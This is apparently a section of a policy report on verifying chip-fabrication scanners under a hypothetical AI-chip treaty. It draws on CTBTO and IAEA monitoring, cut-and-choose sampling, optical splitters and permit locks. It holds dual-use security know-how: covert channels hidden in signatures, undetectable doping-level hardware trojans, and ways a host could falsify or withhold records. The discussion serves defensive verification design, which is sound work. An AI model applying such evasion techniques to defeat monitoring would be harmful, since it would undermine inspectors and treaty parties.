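The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), each station generates its private key inside a security token and signs its data with an elliptic-curve scheme. Switches on the vaults and cabinets report intrusions. Analysts also compare each station with the rest of the network, and the data centre does not use data with invalid signatures to detect explosions. Station operators still worked with keys and certificates in April 2026, when the CTBTO scheduled a course on them (*Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*).

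Elliptic-curve signatures of this type contain a random number, so a rigged station could hide messages in them. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, gives a possible reason for choosing such signatures. It describes an unnamed monitoring organisation, very similar to the CTBTO, whose members preferred DSA to RSA because RSA keys can also encrypt data and governments did not want to spread encryption technology. Those members could all see the monitoring data already, whereas a scanner's owner has much more to lose from a hidden message.

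The IAEA has a closer equivalent, because its cameras watch inside other people's plants. It has counted more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Its newer cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection. An inner unit protects the optical sensor, the keys and the main electronics, so an attacker can't simply cut the cable between the sensor and the electronics that sign its data. The IAEA also encrypts the data so outsiders can't see inside the plant. But a host without the decryption key can't read what leaves the camera, which is the situation Simmons wanted to avoid.

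Sandia's rules for its newer sensors closely resemble those suggested earlier for a scanner module. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) requires every sensor to sign data at the source, number its messages, and destroy its private key if someone tampers with the enclosure.

### How both sides could check the hardware

Engineers from both sides could design the module together and agree on every chip, wire and line of code. Publishing the design would also let outside experts look for flaws. Crawford and Chadwick report that the monitoring organisation used open-source cryptographic software so that its members could read the code, while some contractors placed private code in escrow.

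OpenTitan, an open-source project that Google and several partners started, publishes the logic design and firmware of a root-of-trust chip. The factory and the inspectors could build on these instead of starting from nothing, but they would still need to add a tamper-sensing enclosure and the program that signs exposure records.

A published design is useful only if the chip in the module matches it. A chipmaker's failure-analysis laboratory could check this by comparing the chip's layers with the design. But Cankaya notes that researchers have hidden a malicious change in the doping, the tiny amounts of added atoms that control how transistors behave. Such a change leaves the layout the same and is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

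Testing can find some changes without destroying the chip. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists work on differential fuzz testing for monitoring equipment in foreign countries. Testers feed large numbers of unusual inputs to a device and compare its behaviour with that of a trusted copy. This should work well against careless changes, but it could miss a hidden function that is triggered only by a secret 64-bit code. At a million inputs a second, trying every code would take more than half a million years.

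#### Destroying some modules and using the rest

*Nuclear Command and Control* describes an approach called cut and choose, in which one side builds more devices than it needs and the other takes some apart. The inspectors could build 400 modules for the 314 EUV scanners, for example, and the factories could choose 86 at random to destroy. If a of the 400 modules contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that none of them is among the 86 is

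(314/400) × (313/399) × (312/398) × …

with a factors in all. The table also shows the effect of building twice as many modules as needed and destroying half.

| Altered modules | All escape if the factories destroy 86 of 400 | All escape if they destroy 314 of 628 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

At the earlier assumption of $20,000 per module, destroying 86 would cost only about $1.7 million and destroying 314 about $6.3 million.

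If both sides helped build the modules, neither should choose alone which ones to destroy. Cankaya describes a coin-flip method that would work here. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to make the choice. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match. The same method could assign the remaining modules to scanners, so that nobody could steer an altered one to a particular factory.

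Sampling is unlikely to catch a single altered module. It also can't detect changes that the laboratory doesn't know how to find. If every module has the same design flaw, the samples will match the drawings. Sampling is also of little use unless both sides guard the remaining modules until installation, because somebody could swap them on the way. Recalling modules from service would help detect tampering after installation.

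#### Old chips and glass splitters

Another option is to use electronics simple enough to check completely. The 6502, a processor from 1975, has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an optical microscope. The two sides could also buy chips made long before anyone thought of putting them in a scanner, which makes sabotage during their manufacture unlikely.

A chip like this could easily count scan triggers, even at 8.3 a second, and add up the fields on each wafer. It would be far too slow to sign every wafer with a modern algorithm, so a newer chip would have to do that, and the old chip could then check the new one. Spare parts would be a problem over 30 years. Large, well-understood circuits are also easier for the host to probe, so the enclosure would have to provide most of the protection.

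Cankaya and colleagues have designed a system for AI data centres that needs no jointly trusted chip, though they have tested it only in simulation. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, copies the data to two processors, one from each side. The inspectors' processor sends out a hash. The host's processor receives a copy of that message and compares it with its own hash, so it would notice any extra information. Both sides need to inspect only the splitter, which has no software or transistors.

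In a scanner, the splitter could sit between the dose control board and two modules in separate enclosures. The inspectors would trust their own module to receive the real data, and the factory would trust its own to detect leaks. This approach seems more promising than trying to prove that one complex chip has no hidden functions. But it needs optical signals, which some boards may not have, and guards or cameras to stop the host from moving the splitter. It also can't detect data that was falsified before it reached the splitter.

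### How much the inspectors need to see

The factory would want to limit what leaves the building even if it trusted the module. One method is a link that carries data only outwards, with a laser at the module's end and a light detector at the other. Nobody outside could use the link to send the module commands or hack it, but data could still leak out through it. Inspectors could also no longer send random numbers remotely to check that the replies were recent, and would have to rely on the module's clock and counter. A second link, carrying only a 32-byte random number inwards once a day, would restore the check. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly uses one-way links to send challenges into a guarded computer.

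The factory could also review each record before releasing it. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device for monitoring nuclear warheads, called the Red Box, that allows this kind of review. The Red Box checks that the data come from genuine sensors, signs the data and gives them to the host. The host can remove sensitive parts before forwarding the data, and the inspector can still trust the rest.

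A scanner's module could get the same result by hashing each item in the record separately and signing the list of hashes. To hide the dose, the factory would send only its hash, and the inspector could still check the signature on the whole list. The module would have to add a long random number to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, if a dose had only 4,000 plausible values, an inspector could hash all of them in a moment and see which one matched.

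Whatever the factory releases after review is still authentic, but review lets the host delay or withhold evidence. The treaty would need a deadline for releasing records and a list of items the factory could never remove. These should include the record number, the mask identity and the number of fields.

The module could reveal even less by reporting only totals. It could report how many fields the scanner printed with each registered mask that day, and leave out the dose, focus and alignment data that make up the recipe. Inspectors could count chips from these totals, although they could also work out which products were selling well. They could no longer check for forgery by comparing pulse energies with stage movements, so they would have to trust that the module had received true data and added them up correctly.

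The best compromise is probably to send totals and keep the details in the factory, with a daily hash to prevent later changes. Inspectors could then choose some records at random and examine them on a guarded computer inside the factory. In the earlier example, one scanner makes 800,000 wafer passes a year, and hiding 10,000 AI chips would mean falsifying about 3,340 of them. If inspectors opened one record in a thousand, they would have about a 3.5 percent chance of missing all the false ones. This assumes that the host falsified the records rather than left them out, and that the details of a false record would give it away, which a good simulator could prevent.

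### Should the module be able to stop the scanner?

A module that only reports is much easier for a factory to accept. The test-ban stations and the IAEA's cameras collect evidence, and governments decide what to do about it. If a reporting module fails, the inspectors lose some data but the factory keeps working. If the module could also stop scanners, the same fault could be very expensive. At the earlier false-alarm rate, about 31 of the 314 EUV modules would fail each year. If each failure stopped a scanner for three days, and each hour of downtime cost $50,000, the world's factories would lose about $112 million a year.

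Hackers would also want control of a stop command, because anyone who could send it to every module could halt most of the world's production of advanced chips. In a war, the inspectors' government might want to use it. After the reports about Taiwan, a factory would have good reason to worry about this.

The case for stopping the scanner is that reports may come too late. A host could disconnect the module, print 10,000 AI chips in 33 hours, and then spend a month blaming a faulty cable. Reporting deters the host only if the host expects a serious penalty, and governments often disagree about penalties. If the scanner could not run without the module, the host would at least be slowed down.

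The United States has used technical locks on equipment in other countries. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, partly because an ally might seize the weapons. The United States could decide by itself how to protect those weapons because it owned them, but a factory owns its scanner and would have to agree to the lock.

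Inspectors could stop a scanner by letting its permit expire instead of sending a remote command. The module would hold a permit that lasts a week and let the scanner run until it expired, and inspectors would renew the permit every day while the reports were in order. A short network failure would then have no effect, and nobody could stop all the scanners at once. Who holds the key that signs the permits is a separate choice.

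The length of the permit determines the balance between the two risks. A scanner with a week left on its permit could still print about 50,000 large AI chips before it stopped, compared with about 7,000 if the permit lasted only a day. But a one-day permit would make the factory depend on inspectors renewing it every day, including during a political crisis.

For scanners already in factories, a reporting module seems better than a lock, which would require more invasive changes and be harder to get the host to accept. For new scanners, the maker could build in a lock with permits that last a week or more, and keep the lock turned off until both sides had seen how often the reporting module failed.
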